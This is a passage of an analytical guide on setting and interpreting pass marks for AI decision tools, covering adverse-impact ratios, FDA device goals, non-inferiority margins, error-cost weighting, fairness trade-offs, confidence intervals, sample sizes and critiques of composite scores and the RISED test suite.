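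A hiring process can also pass as a whole when one step fails. If the whole process shows no adverse impact, agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine each step. Suppose an AI tool passes 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women to interview, a ratio of 0.7, and the interviewers then hire 70 men and 63 women. The overall ratio is 0.9, so usually nobody would examine the tool. A runbook for the tool should therefore test that step separately. Federal policy on AI hiring tools grew out of the same guidelines. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how existing employment law may apply when an employer assesses such tools for adverse impact.

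The rule has since lost much of its federal backing. A 2025 executive order aimed to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). This liability applies when a practice disadvantages one group more than others, intentionally or not. The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

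On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but National Law Review found that the commission had not yet issued one.

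The statute remains in force. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971, and in 1991 Congress set out in law how to prove them. Crowell & Moring advise that employers can still face such claims, because the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law. American employers therefore have a reason to calculate the ratio, even though federal agencies are unlikely to act on it.

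The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection applies beyond hiring. The office argues that a numerical test of group outcomes pressures employers to make decisions by race so that they pass. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others in a promotion exam. The city had to either keep the results and risk a lawsuit or discard them because of race. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding them was unlawful. A team whose tool has a ratio of 0.78 faces similar pressure, since the quickest way to reach 0.8 would be to give each group its own cut-off. A runbook can reduce that pressure if a low ratio leads the team to examine the tool's inputs and their relevance to the job, instead of causing an automatic fail.

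### Goals agreed with a regulator

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR. The system analyses photographs of the retina to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in patients with diabetes. It was the first device the agency authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The trial's goals, fixed in advance, were sensitivity of at least 85% and specificity of at least 82.5%. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 patients, and the main analysis covered 819. The device found 173 of the 198 patients with the disease (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%).

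These goals set a separate limit for each kind of error, which avoids the main fault of an accuracy floor. They also apply to one disease, one type of patient and one setting. The same results would fail under CDDO's floors, because the device was correct for 89% of patients and R3 requires 92%. Sensitivity was also close to its goal, and five more missed patients would have put it below 85%. Whether such a narrow margin should count as a pass is a statistical question, separate from where the 85% came from.

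Goals set for one device may be a poor guide to those for another. In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps primary care doctors decide whether to refer a suspicious skin lesion to a specialist. Its main study included 1,579 lesions, of which 224 were cancers. The device flagged 95.5% of the cancers but cleared only 20.7% of the harmless lesions. It would not have been authorised if it had been held to IDx-DR's specificity goal of 82.5%.

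There is a reasonable case for accepting so many needless flags. A doctor already suspects these lesions, and a false flag leads to a specialist's appointment that the patient might have had anyway, while a missed melanoma can be fatal. But the device's accuracy was only about 31%, less than half the minimum CDDO sets for a low-risk internal lookup. A device that never flagged anything would have scored 86% and passed at R2.

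Goals like these take time to agree on and work only for a narrowly defined use. A sensitivity goal of 85% allows a device to wrongly clear up to 15 in every 100 people with the disease. A trial can show whether the device meets that goal, but the regulator has to decide whether that many missed cases is acceptable.

### Comparison with current practice

An agency with no regulator to consult can set a pass mark by comparing the tool with the method it would replace. The tool might have to be better (superiority) or only not much worse (non-inferiority). Non-inferiority tests are common where a tool saves labour. They depend on a margin, the largest loss of performance that the organisation will accept in return for that saving. The team fixes the margin before the trial, and the tool passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference (the range of values compatible with the data)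 lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast cancer screening study that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, used a margin of 15%. It compared the usual reading of mammograms by two radiologists with reading by one radiologist plus an AI system, in 55,581 women. The two radiologists detected 250 cancers, and the radiologist with the AI system detected 261, a ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The lower end of the interval had to stay above 0.85, so the combination passed easily. The AI system alone also passed, with 246 cancers detected and a ratio of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04).

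The margin is as much a value judgement as any floor. A true loss of 15% would mean about 37 undetected cancers in a group of this size. Someone has to decide whether the radiologists' time is worth that risk, and a patient and a hospital manager might choose different margins. A much stricter margin would not have changed the verdict for the radiologist with the AI system, but a margin of 5% would have changed it for the AI system alone.

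Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that people vary in skill, so a team must also choose whether to compare the tool with the average human or the best one. If there are several measures, the team must decide whether the tool has to match people on all of them. They give the example of a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a general practitioner first. A melanoma tool that replaces the dermatologists should outperform them, but one that only supplements the general practitioner could help even if it is worse than a dermatologist.

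For the benefits agency, the tool should be compared with the plain rule based on changes of income, because random selection would be too weak a baseline. The rule found 380 wrong claims. With a margin of 5%, a tool would have to find at least 361 with a queue of the same length, ignoring statistical uncertainty. The benefits tool found 400, so it passes.

Performance can also decline over a series of replacements. If each new tool is allowed to be 5% worse than the last, five replacements in a row could lose almost 23% of the original performance without any tool failing its test. The agency can prevent this by always comparing new tools with the original method, or with a fixed record of its results.

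Comparing a tool with current practice is least useful where that practice is poor or doesn't exist. A tool can match a bad method and still do serious harm. If an agency has never checked claims before payment, it has no earlier error rate to match, so it has to ask directly how much harm is acceptable.

### The cost of each error

Decision analysts answer that question with a calculation. Suppose that letting a wrong claim through is nine times as bad as checking a correct one, and that the tool gives a claim a probability *p* of being wrong. If the agency doesn't check the claim, the expected harm is 9*p*. If it does, the expected harm is 1 − *p*. Checking is better when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* is above 10%. In general, if a missed case is *r* times as bad as a needless flag, the cut-off should be 1/(1 + *r*).

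This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If the tool doubles every risk, a claim it scores at 10% really has a 5% risk, and the agency will act as though a missed claim were nineteen times as bad as a needless check.

The harm ratio fixes the cut-off, but it can also produce a pass mark, through a measure called net benefit. Net benefit counts the true cases found and subtracts the needless flags, after dividing those by the harm ratio:

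net benefit = (true flags − false flags ÷ *r*) ÷ number of cases

With a ratio of nine, the benefits tool's 950 needless flags cancel out about 106 of the 400 wrong claims it found. That leaves 294, or a net benefit of 0.029 per claim. Checking nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a negative result means the agency would do better to switch the tool off.

The next table shows the net number of wrong claims found each month, before dividing by the 10,000 cases. "Lower cut-off" is the version of the tool that found 450 wrong claims and flagged 1,900 correct ones.

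| Policy | Ratio 1 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 9 | Ratio 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain rule | −590 | 138 | 272 | 355 |
| Tool | −550 | 163 | 294 | 376 |
| Tool, lower cut-off | −1,450 | −25 | 239 | 401 |
| Check everybody | −9,000 | −1,875 | −556 | 256 |

The first column uses a harm ratio of one, as accuracy does, which means a missed case and a needless flag count as equally bad. On that assumption, checking nobody is the best policy, and the tool's deficit of 550 claims corresponds to the 5.5 points by which its accuracy falls short of 95%. Hardly anyone who buys a tool to find rare cases thinks the two errors are equally harmful, but an accuracy floor treats them that way.

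Lowering the cut-off raised sensitivity to 90%, which got the tool past the earlier pass mark of 85%. But the third column shows that, at a ratio of nine, the lower cut-off makes the tool worse than the plain rule. It catches 50 more wrong claims but adds 950 needless checks, or nineteen for each extra claim caught, so it is worthwhile only if a missed claim is more than nineteen times as bad as a needless check.

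A sensible pass mark for the agency would therefore be a net benefit higher than the plain rule's. At a ratio of nine, the tool's net benefit exceeds the rule's by 22 wrong claims a month. However, net benefit leaves out limits on staff and the cost of running and monitoring a model. At a ratio of 39, the lower cut-off has the highest net benefit, but the officers could not clear its queue.

The ratio is hard to choose because the agency loses money when a wrong claim gets through, while a claimant bears the delay when a correct claim is held. If the finance team chooses alone, it has a strong reason to pick a high ratio. A group that represents claimants could reasonably argue for a lower one, especially for people who can't pay their rent without the money. The agency could calculate the results at both ratios. The tool beats the plain rule at any ratio between four and nine, so the two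 sides would not need to agree on an exact number before approving it.

Some ethicists reject setting any ratio between the two kinds of error. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that a single weight for the two assumes, controversially, that a patient's death can be measured against the efficiency of a health system. The objection has force, but any cut-off on a calibrated probability implies a ratio, even if nobody writes it down.

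### Conflicting measures of fairness

A pass mark for the subgroup gap has to specify what should be equal across groups, and three options seem fair. The tool could find the same share of wrong claims in each group (equal sensitivity). It could flag the same share of correct claims in each group (equal false-flag rates). Or its flags could be equally likely to be right in each group.

When base rates differ between groups, a tool that finds some real cases but also raises some false flags cannot equalise all three measures: the share of cases found, the share of flags that are right, and the false-flag rate. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong in one group and 10% in another, with 10,000 claims in each. The tool finds 80% of the wrong claims in both groups, and about 30% of its flags are right in both. In the first group, it flags 400 wrong claims and 950 correct ones. In the second, it flags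 800 wrong claims, so it must also flag 1,900 correct ones to keep the same share of right flags. It therefore flags 10% of correct claims in the first group and 21% in the second. The agency could equalise these false-flag rates, but then at least one of the other two measures would have to differ.

A dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, illustrates this conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company that sold it replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates. Chouldechova published a proof of the conflict in 2017, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a closely related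 result.

A team that chooses its fairness measure after the test can usually find one on which its tool looks fair. For the benefits tool, the false-flag rate is the strongest candidate for the main measure, because the people harmed are those whose payments are held for no reason. A cancer screening programme might choose sensitivity, since a missed tumour is worse for its patients than a false alarm. Neither measure shows whether the recorded base rates are fair. If officers have checked one group more often, they will have found more wrong claims in it.

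### The case for and against written floors

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't give a number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that no purely technical method could supply one, because a team makes value judgements when it chooses the measures, decides how much each one counts, picks the test data and sets the pass mark. Each judgement affects the next. A pass mark of 90% is hard to interpret without knowing what was measured and on whom.

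Some of these judgements are easy to miss. The F-score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct. A parameter lets the team favour one or the other, but its effect isn't proportional, so a regulator who sees only the final score would struggle to tell which error the team cared about more. A team can also balance its test data by sex and by ethnicity and still have too few Black women to measure how well the tool works for them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across the AI Act's high-risk uses. They want providers to document their reasons and regulators to develop the expertise to question those reasons.

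CDDO offers default thresholds to overcome departments' reluctance to deploy anything, and describes them as "explicit, not judgemental". Bellibatlu and colleagues also supply default pass marks, for clinical tools. Fixing a number in advance also makes excuses harder. Without a pass mark, a team that scores 88% can always explain why 88% is appropriate, but with a floor of 92% it has to ask the AI Governance Board for an exception.

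Both arguments are sound, but they concern different decisions. The examples of DermaSensor and the tool that flags nobody support Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' case against central accuracy floors, because one number cannot serve a skin cancer device, a benefits queue and a chatbot. If CDDO enforced its floors, agencies with tools for rare conditions would either routinely need exceptions or raise their cut-offs until the tools found almost nothing. That doesn't mean each team should be free to judge its results case by case. Documentation alone is weak protection, because a provider can thoroughly document a bad choice.

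The FDA's goals for IDx-DR suggest a compromise in which a central body requires numbers in advance but lets them vary with the use. CDDO could replace its accuracy floor for scoring tools with a requirement to record, before testing begins, a harm ratio, a comparator and a limit for each kind of error. The benefits agency's entry might read: "Missing one wrong claim counts as much as nine needless checks, as agreed with the claimants' panel. The tool must have a higher net benefit than the income-change rule. It may flag no more than 10% of correct claims overall, and no more than 12% in any group." Outsiders could dispute any of these numbers, but the team could not change them unnoticed after seeing the results.

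## From a test result to a verdict

A test covers only a sample of the cases a tool will handle, so even with a pass mark set, an agency still has to decide how to read the result. Suppose the benefits agency tests a second tool, which reads each application and decides which benefit officers should assess it for. Any wrong choice delays the claimant by about the same time, so accuracy is a fair measure, and the agency adopts CDDO's R3 floor of 92% as its pass mark. The tool gets 376 of 400 test cases right, or 94%.

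The score is above the 92% threshold, but a different 400 applications would have given a different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If the agency repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the tool's true accuracy. Wilson's method, a common choice for proportions, gives an interval of 91.2% to 95.9%. The verdict is inconclusive because the lower end is below 92%, so the agency can't rule out that the tool falls short.

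### Intervals and sample size

Under Wilson's method, a tool passes if its score exceeds the mark by more than

1.96 × √(mark × (1 − mark) ÷ number of cases)

With a mark of 92% and 400 cases, the margin is about 2.7 points. The tool passes with 379 or more right answers and fails with 357 or fewer, and anything in between is inconclusive. If the tool scored 94%, the agency would need about 707 cases to pass it.

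If the agency plans for exactly 707 cases, a tool with a true accuracy of 94% would pass only about half the time, because it would score below 94% in about half of all tests. For an 80% chance of passing, the agency needs roughly 1,340 cases. A more accurate tool needs fewer cases. One with a true accuracy of 96% would pass the 400-case test about nine times in ten.

The runbook also has to specify whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in companies, uses a one-sided 95% bound. That allows a 5% chance of wrongly passing a tool whose true score is exactly the pass mark, compared with 2.5% for the two-sided interval above. With a one-sided bound, a tool that scores 94% would need about 500 cases to pass instead of 707.

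Real acceptance tests are often much smaller. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) describes a system, now in production, that estimates cargo deck space. The system was right in 35 of 42 cases (83%), with an interval of 71% to 93%. The verdict would have been inconclusive with a pass mark of either 75% or 90%.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), the benchmark experiments needed about 15% of the available samples to estimate a score to within three points, around 30% for two points, and about 50% for 1.5 points. A team can save effort by first deciding how precise the verdict needs to be.

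The trial of IDx-DR, a device that looks for diabetic eye disease, shows how the choice of rule can change the verdict. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, reported that the device exceeded its sensitivity goal of 85%. Their planned statistical model put sensitivity at 87.2%, with an interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. Under the interval rule, the sensitivity result would be inconclusive because the interval extends below 85%. Specificity would pass easily, since its interval began at 88.3% and the goal was 82.5%.

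The trial also had separate hypotheses about inferiority. Abràmoff and colleagues considered these ruled out even in a worst case where the interval for sensitivity began at 76.7%, so the inferiority limit for sensitivity must have been 76.7% or lower. In effect, the whole interval had to be above a lower limit, and the best estimate had to be above a higher goal. This design is defensible because the device was clearly better than ophthalmologists examining eyes directly, who had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% in earlier studies. A runbook can use the same design if it states both numbers and explains which one the whole interval has to exceed.

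Forty patients had no reference grading to compare with the device's answer. In the worst case, where the device was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The runbook should therefore state in advance how the team will count unusable cases.

### What to do with an inconclusive verdict

Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested whether 28 AI models know Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the state subsidises and on what conditions. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote a decision rule with three outcomes before running any model. Models passed if the leading model's whole interval was above the mark and failed if it was all below. If the interval crossed the mark, the benchmark needed more questions. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly (92.7%), with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%.

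Epstein raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results, arguing that a one-in-ten error rate is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. The verdict is inconclusive under either mark, but if the model kept the same score, about 350 questions would be enough to fail it at 95%, and about 475 would be enough to pass it at 90%. The clinical argument may be right, but, as Epstein notes, the change made a fail easier to reach and a pass harder.

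Errors in the answer key can matter as much as sample size. One question asked how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. The key came from a 2017 review that a 2020 guideline had superseded, so 19 of the 28 models lost the mark for giving the current answer. Correcting the key raised the leading model from 126 right answers to 127. If the key were also wrong on two questions that model was marked right on, its verdict at 95% would change to a fail. The confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the key or for variation between runs. When Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions, 2.8% of the results differed.

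If a team responds to an inconclusive verdict by adding cases until the tool passes, it gives the tool extra chances to pass by luck. For a tool exactly at the pass mark, checking the result at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of at least one false pass from 2.5% to about 7%. Epstein's rule has this weakness because it sets no maximum number of questions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) permits more sampling only if the team planned it beforehand or uses a statistical method designed for repeated checks. While the verdict is inconclusive, the existing system stays in place, as it would after a rejection. The team still logs the two outcomes separately, because a rejected tool needs repair, while a tool with an inconclusive result may only need a larger test.

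The team must also keep the cases it uses to adjust a tool separate from those it uses to judge it. In *READY or Not*, a system handles the cases where its score is high enough and passes the rest to people. The testers use development cases to set the cut-off, aiming five points above the required success rate, then freeze it and use 375 new cases for the verdict. The extra five points make sense because a tool that only just reaches the required rate in development will probably get an inconclusive result in the final test. But the confidence bound covers only the cases the system handles itself. The rest of the calculation relies on an assumption, for which *READY or Not* gives no confidence level.

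### Small groups and rare errors

Comparing subgroups requires a much larger test. Suppose that in 40 of the agency's 400 cases, the claimant filled in the form with an interpreter's help. The tool was right in 36 of those cases (90%) and in 340 of the other 360 (94.4%). The gap is 4.4 points, just inside CDDO's five-point limit for an R3 tool. But the margin of error on that gap is almost ten points either way, so the true gap could be zero or more than twice the limit.

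More cases would help only if the true gap is well below the five-point limit. If the gap were two points, the agency could show that it is under the limit with about 555 cases in each group. If the gap were 4.4 points, the agency would need nearly 18,000 in each. For a group that makes up a tenth of claimants, the agency would do better to collect extra cases from that group than to enlarge the whole test.

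Rare errors cause a similar problem. Suppose the second tool must recognise applications from people who are terminally ill, so that officers can pay them quickly, and it handles 300 of these without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of it making no mistakes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The agency can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that after *n* cases with no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

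An upper limit of 1% may still be too high. If the agency receives 2,000 such applications a year, the clean test is compatible with almost 20 dying people a year waiting in the wrong queue. To support a rate below one in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 cases with no mistakes. If there is one mistake in the test, the agency would need about 475 cases to support a rate below 1%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from AI models. A clean run of 138 prompts halves the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 clean prompts reduce the odds by only 23%. Below some rate, no practical number of ordinary test cases provides useful evidence of safety.

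A harder test can provide more evidence per case. In Kaur's illustrative example, a procedure provokes a failure in 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. One clean result from it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. The agency could write applications that mention a terminal diagnosis only in a scanned letter, or misspell it. Failures on these would help it find weaknesses, but the failure rate wouldn't estimate the rate among real claimants. All these calculations assume independent cases, so 300 near-copies of one application provide far less evidence than 300 different ones.

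### The burden of proof

The interval rule treats a tool as unfit until the evidence shows otherwise. A runbook could do the reverse and block a tool only if the whole interval lies below the mark. Under that rule, the second tool, which got 376 cases right, would go live.

Making the agency prove that a tool is bad rewards poor testing. A tool that gets eight of ten cases right scores 80%, but the interval around that score runs from 49% to 94%. This result doesn't show that the tool's accuracy is below 92%, so it would launch, while a tool with the same score on 400 cases would not. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) warns against this reasoning in drug trials. A trial that fails to find an effect hasn't proved that there is none, because it may have been too small.

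Requiring proof that a tool is good also harms claimants if the current method is poor, because they remain subject to it while the agency collects more cases. Kaur bases the amount of evidence required on how harmful a false approval is compared with a delay, using a calculation similar to the one for a cut-off. If launching a bad tool is nine times as harmful as delaying a good one, the agency should launch when it is more than 90% sure that the tool is good. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, 50% is enough. A confidence interval doesn't give this probability directly, because the probability also depends on what the agency knew before the test.

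For most high-stakes tools, the provider or the team that wants to launch should have to prove that the tool meets the threshold. They decide how many cases to test, and a rule that makes it harder to pass with a small sample gives them a reason to test properly.

### Several gates at once

A runbook usually has several pass marks, and how it combines them changes the risk of a wrong verdict. If success on any one measure were enough, every extra measure would give a bad tool another chance to pass. FDA calculates that if each measure has a 2.5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is about 5% for two independent measures, 7% for three and 22% for ten. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence on each measure.

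No such correction is necessary for false approval if the tool must pass every gate. A tool with too high a false-flag rate can pass the false-flag gate only by luck, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%, however well the tool does on other gates. Adding gates can only lower its chance of approval. For the same reason, FDA makes no adjustment when a drug must succeed on all of its main measures, called co-primary endpoints.

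Requiring a tool to pass every gate makes good tools fail more often. If a good tool passes each of eight independent gates 95% of the time, it passes all eight only 66% of the time. If the team plans each test to give a good tool an 80% chance of passing, a common choice in clinical trials, the figure drops to 17%. Gates that use the same cases are seldom fully independent, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. A runbook with eight gates should still either use larger tests or drop any gate whose result nobody would act on.

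The problem of multiple chances returns when a team tests several versions. If ten versions all fall short and each has a 2.5% chance of passing on a separate sample, the chance of at least one false pass is 22%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore limits the chance of a false approval across the whole series of versions. The agency could do this by requiring a winning version to pass again on previously unused cases.

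### Composite scores

Some frameworks combine everything into one number instead. Jhpiego's *The Deployable AI Index* (2026) does so for health systems in richer and poorer countries. Jhpiego, a global health organisation affiliated with Johns Hopkins University, rates the project from 1 to 5 on several factors and converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is:

index = (readiness × safety × economics) ÷ friction

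Readiness is the geometric mean of four ratings (purpose, people, process and performance), which is the fourth root of their product. Safety is the lower of the ratings for data protection and reliability. Economics falls as costs rise above a reasonable budget or funding becomes less secure. Friction runs from 1 to 2 and measures how hard the tool is to introduce. An index of 0.25 means the tool is ready for a small pilot, 0.5 for a limited rollout and 0.75 for full production. If the tool misses any minimum rating, the index is zero.

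A geometric mean penalises a weak factor more than an ordinary average would, but high ratings on other factors can still hide it. A project rated 5, 5, 5 and 2 scores 0.71 for readiness, while one rated 3.5 on everything scores 0.63. Because the formula multiplies its parts, funding can also make up for poor performance. In Jhpiego's worked example, permanent funding would double the index, so even if the performance rating then fell from 4 to 2.5, the index would still be about two-thirds higher than before.

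In the example, a rural hospital wants to use AI to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Jhpiego describes its index of 0.018 as "Pilot-ready", although the minimum for a pilot is 0.25, about 14 times higher. The hospital's process rating is 2.0 because most of its diagnostic pathway is informal or on paper. Earlier in the same document, a process rating of 2.2 blocks deployment because it is below the pilot gate of 2.5. If Jhpiego had applied that gate here, the index would have been zero.

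In a local test on 200 patients, the tool had a sensitivity of 88%, which Jhpiego's example counts as clearing a minimum of 85%. The example gives no confidence interval, although Jhpiego's own data standards ask for a 95% one. That interval would run from about 83% to 92% even if all 200 patients had tuberculosis, and from 70% to 96% if only 25 did.

Jhpiego has a better rule for uncertain ratings, which lets assessors enter a range and calculate the index at both ends. If the range for a factor straddles a gate, they collect more evidence, and if the index spans two stages, they treat the project as being at the lower one. This amounts to an inconclusive verdict. Jhpiego calls the index a heuristic "pending empirical validation" and wants to test whether low-scoring projects fail more often. Until then, the index is mainly useful for showing which factor needs work. The launch decision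 should rest on the separate gates.

### RISED's tests

RISED, a set of pre-launch tests from Bellibatlu and colleagues, is the most detailed public attempt at an all-gates rule. The name stands for reliability, inclusivity, sensitivity, equity and deployability. "Sensitivity" here means how much a tool's flags depend on the cut-off, not the share of real cases that the tool finds.

| Dimension | What the test measures | Default pass mark |
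|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of cases whose flag changes when the inputs change slightly, averaged over several kinds of change | Below 5% |
| Reliability | Rank correlation between the scores before and after each change | Above 0.95 |
| Inclusivity | Highest subgroup AUROC minus the lowest | At most 0.05 |
| Inclusivity | Calibration error in each subgroup | At most 0.10 |
| Sensitivity | Largest share of cases whose flag changes when the cut-off moves | At most 10% |
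| Sensitivity | Share of cases scoring within 0.05 of the cut-off | At most 15% |
| Deployability | Average time to process a batch of cases | At most 500 milliseconds |
| Deployability | Share of cases whose most influential input is among the three most influential overall | At least 80% |
| Equity (no gate) | Rank correlation between the scores and a separate measure of need | At least 0.70 |
| Equity (no gate) | Difference between a group's average score and its average need | At most 0.10 |

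The reliability test imitates differences in record-keeping, such as a laboratory value in different units. For the benefits tool, the team might enter the same income by the week and by the month. If K is the number of such changes, the score is:

instability = (1 ÷ K) × sum over all changes of (flags that switch ÷ cases)

To calculate a group's calibration error, the team sorts the group's cases into bands by predicted probability. In each band, it measures the gap between the average prediction and the share of cases that turned out positive. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases.

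For the main sensitivity test, the team moves the cut-off from its usual value (0.50 in the worked example) to each of 17 values between 0.10 and 0.90. It works out the share of flags that switch at each value and takes the largest.

Equity doesn't count towards the verdict because its result depends on how the team measures need. In a dataset on readmission to American hospitals, the correlation was 0.15 when the team used readmission as the measure of need and 0.76 when it used previous hospital stays. The model already used previous stays as an input, so the higher figure was partly circular. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat this kind of disagreement as a reason to find an independent measure, which is more sensible than choosing one of the two.

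### RISED's verdicts

RISED estimates uncertainty with a bootstrap, which redraws the test cases at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure each time. It applies the three-way rule to the resulting 95% interval, but only for instability, the subgroup gap and the cut-off test. In an artificial patient dataset, the calibration error for the roughly 114 Asian patients was 0.097, against a limit of 0.10. RISED recorded a pass, although Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is within sampling noise.

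RISED then applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction to the p-values from its eight gates. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 8, the next with 0.05 ÷ 7, and so on up to 0.05, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

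The correction seems to work in the wrong direction. Its stated purpose is to limit false fails, so it requires stronger evidence before a tool fails, but the null hypotheses assume the tool is bad until it is shown to be good. The published p-values don't fit those hypotheses either. On the artificial data, 6.4% of flags switched, so the tool failed the reliability test, yet its p-value against the hypothesis of "5% or more" is below 0.001. A result above 5% can't be strong evidence that the true rate is below 5%. The intervals support the main verdicts without any correction, so an agency that adopts RISED could omit the correction.

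Bellibatlu and colleagues trained a model on each of ten datasets and tested it on held-out cases. Seven of the datasets are medical, including one artificial dataset, and the other three concern credit and income. None of the models was in actual use.

| Dataset | AUROC | Instability (limit 5%) | Subgroup gap (limit 0.05) | Cut-off test (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial patients | 0.961 | 6.4%, fail | 0.059, inconclusive | 19.9%, fail |
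| Heart disease, 1989 | 0.867 | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.118, inconclusive | 34.4%, fail |
| Hospital readmission, 1999–2008 | 0.636 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| Cardiovascular disease survey, 2024 | 0.836 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
| Diabetes survey, 2023 | 0.839 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
| Diabetes survey with laboratory tests, 2021–2023 | 0.964 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |
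| Heart disease telephone survey, 2024 | 0.767 | 3.6%, pass | 0.233, fail | 64.2%, fail |
| German credit | 0.655 | 0.9%, pass | 0.059, inconclusive | 88.5%, fail |
| Adult income | 0.890 | 1.2%, pass | 0.108, fail | 33.9%, fail |
| American census income | 0.866 | 2.1%, pass | 0.053, inconclusive | 39.4%, fail |

Every model passed the speed test. For the last three datasets, Bellibatlu and colleagues also calculated the four-fifths ratio for each protected group. The lowest ratio was 0.92 for German credit, but only 0.12 for adult income and 0.43 for census income. A model can have a high AUROC despite large differences between groups. A high AUROC can also reflect inputs that a live tool wouldn't have. The diabetes model with laboratory tests scored 0.964 partly because it had each person's HbA1c, a blood-sugar measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes.

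### How far to trust RISED's gates

Nine of the ten models failed the cut-off test, and the result for the tenth was inconclusive. The main reason is the range of cut-offs tested, from 0.10 to 0.90. The number of flagged cases can only rise as the cut-off falls, so the largest change from the usual cut-off always comes at one end of the range. With a usual cut-off of 0.50, a model can pass only if no more than 10% of cases score between 0.10 and 0.50 and no more than 10% score between 0.50 and 0.90. A well-calibrated model of an uncertain outcome will often exceed these limits because many people's true risk is 20% or 30%.

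Few users would move a cut-off from 0.50 to 0.10 without a new review, because that means deciding that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless flag, rather than equally bad. RISED's software also reports a narrower range, 0.30 to 0.70, which Bellibatlu and colleagues describe as clinically realistic. On the artificial data, the share of switched flags went above 10% only at cut-offs of 0.25 or lower and 0.80 or higher, so the score would have been under the limit in the narrower range.

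A team could even pass by making its model worse. If it divided every score by ten, virtually none would reach 0.10, so no cut-off in the range would flag anyone and no flags would switch. As Kaur notes of tests in general, one that good and bad systems fail equally often provides no evidence about which kind a system is. In its own test, the agency should use only cut-offs it might plausibly adopt, such as 8% to 12% around a usual cut-off of 10%.

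The subgroup gap has a different fault. It compares the best and worst of several groups, so chance alone widens it. Suppose a tool ranks cases equally well in ten groups, but the AUROC in each has a standard error of 0.03. The expected gap between the highest and lowest is then about 0.09, almost twice RISED's limit. Small groups make this worse. RISED's rules exclude groups of fewer than 30 people from the verdict, but the gap of 0.328 in the 2024 cardiovascular survey includes groups of about 14 and 26. Without them, the gap falls to 0.221. The model still fails, but 0.221 is below the published interval of 0.248 to 0.718, because that interval doesn't account for a different choice of groups.

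The verdict can also depend on which groups are compared. On the artificial data, the gap of 0.059 is between people aged 75 and over and people whose race is recorded as "other". RISED's own definition calls for a separate comparison within each characteristic, and a comparison by race alone gave a gap of 0.031, which is under the limit. A model's AUROC within an age group can be low without any unfairness, because age is often one of a medical model's strongest predictors and the model has less information for ranking people of similar age.

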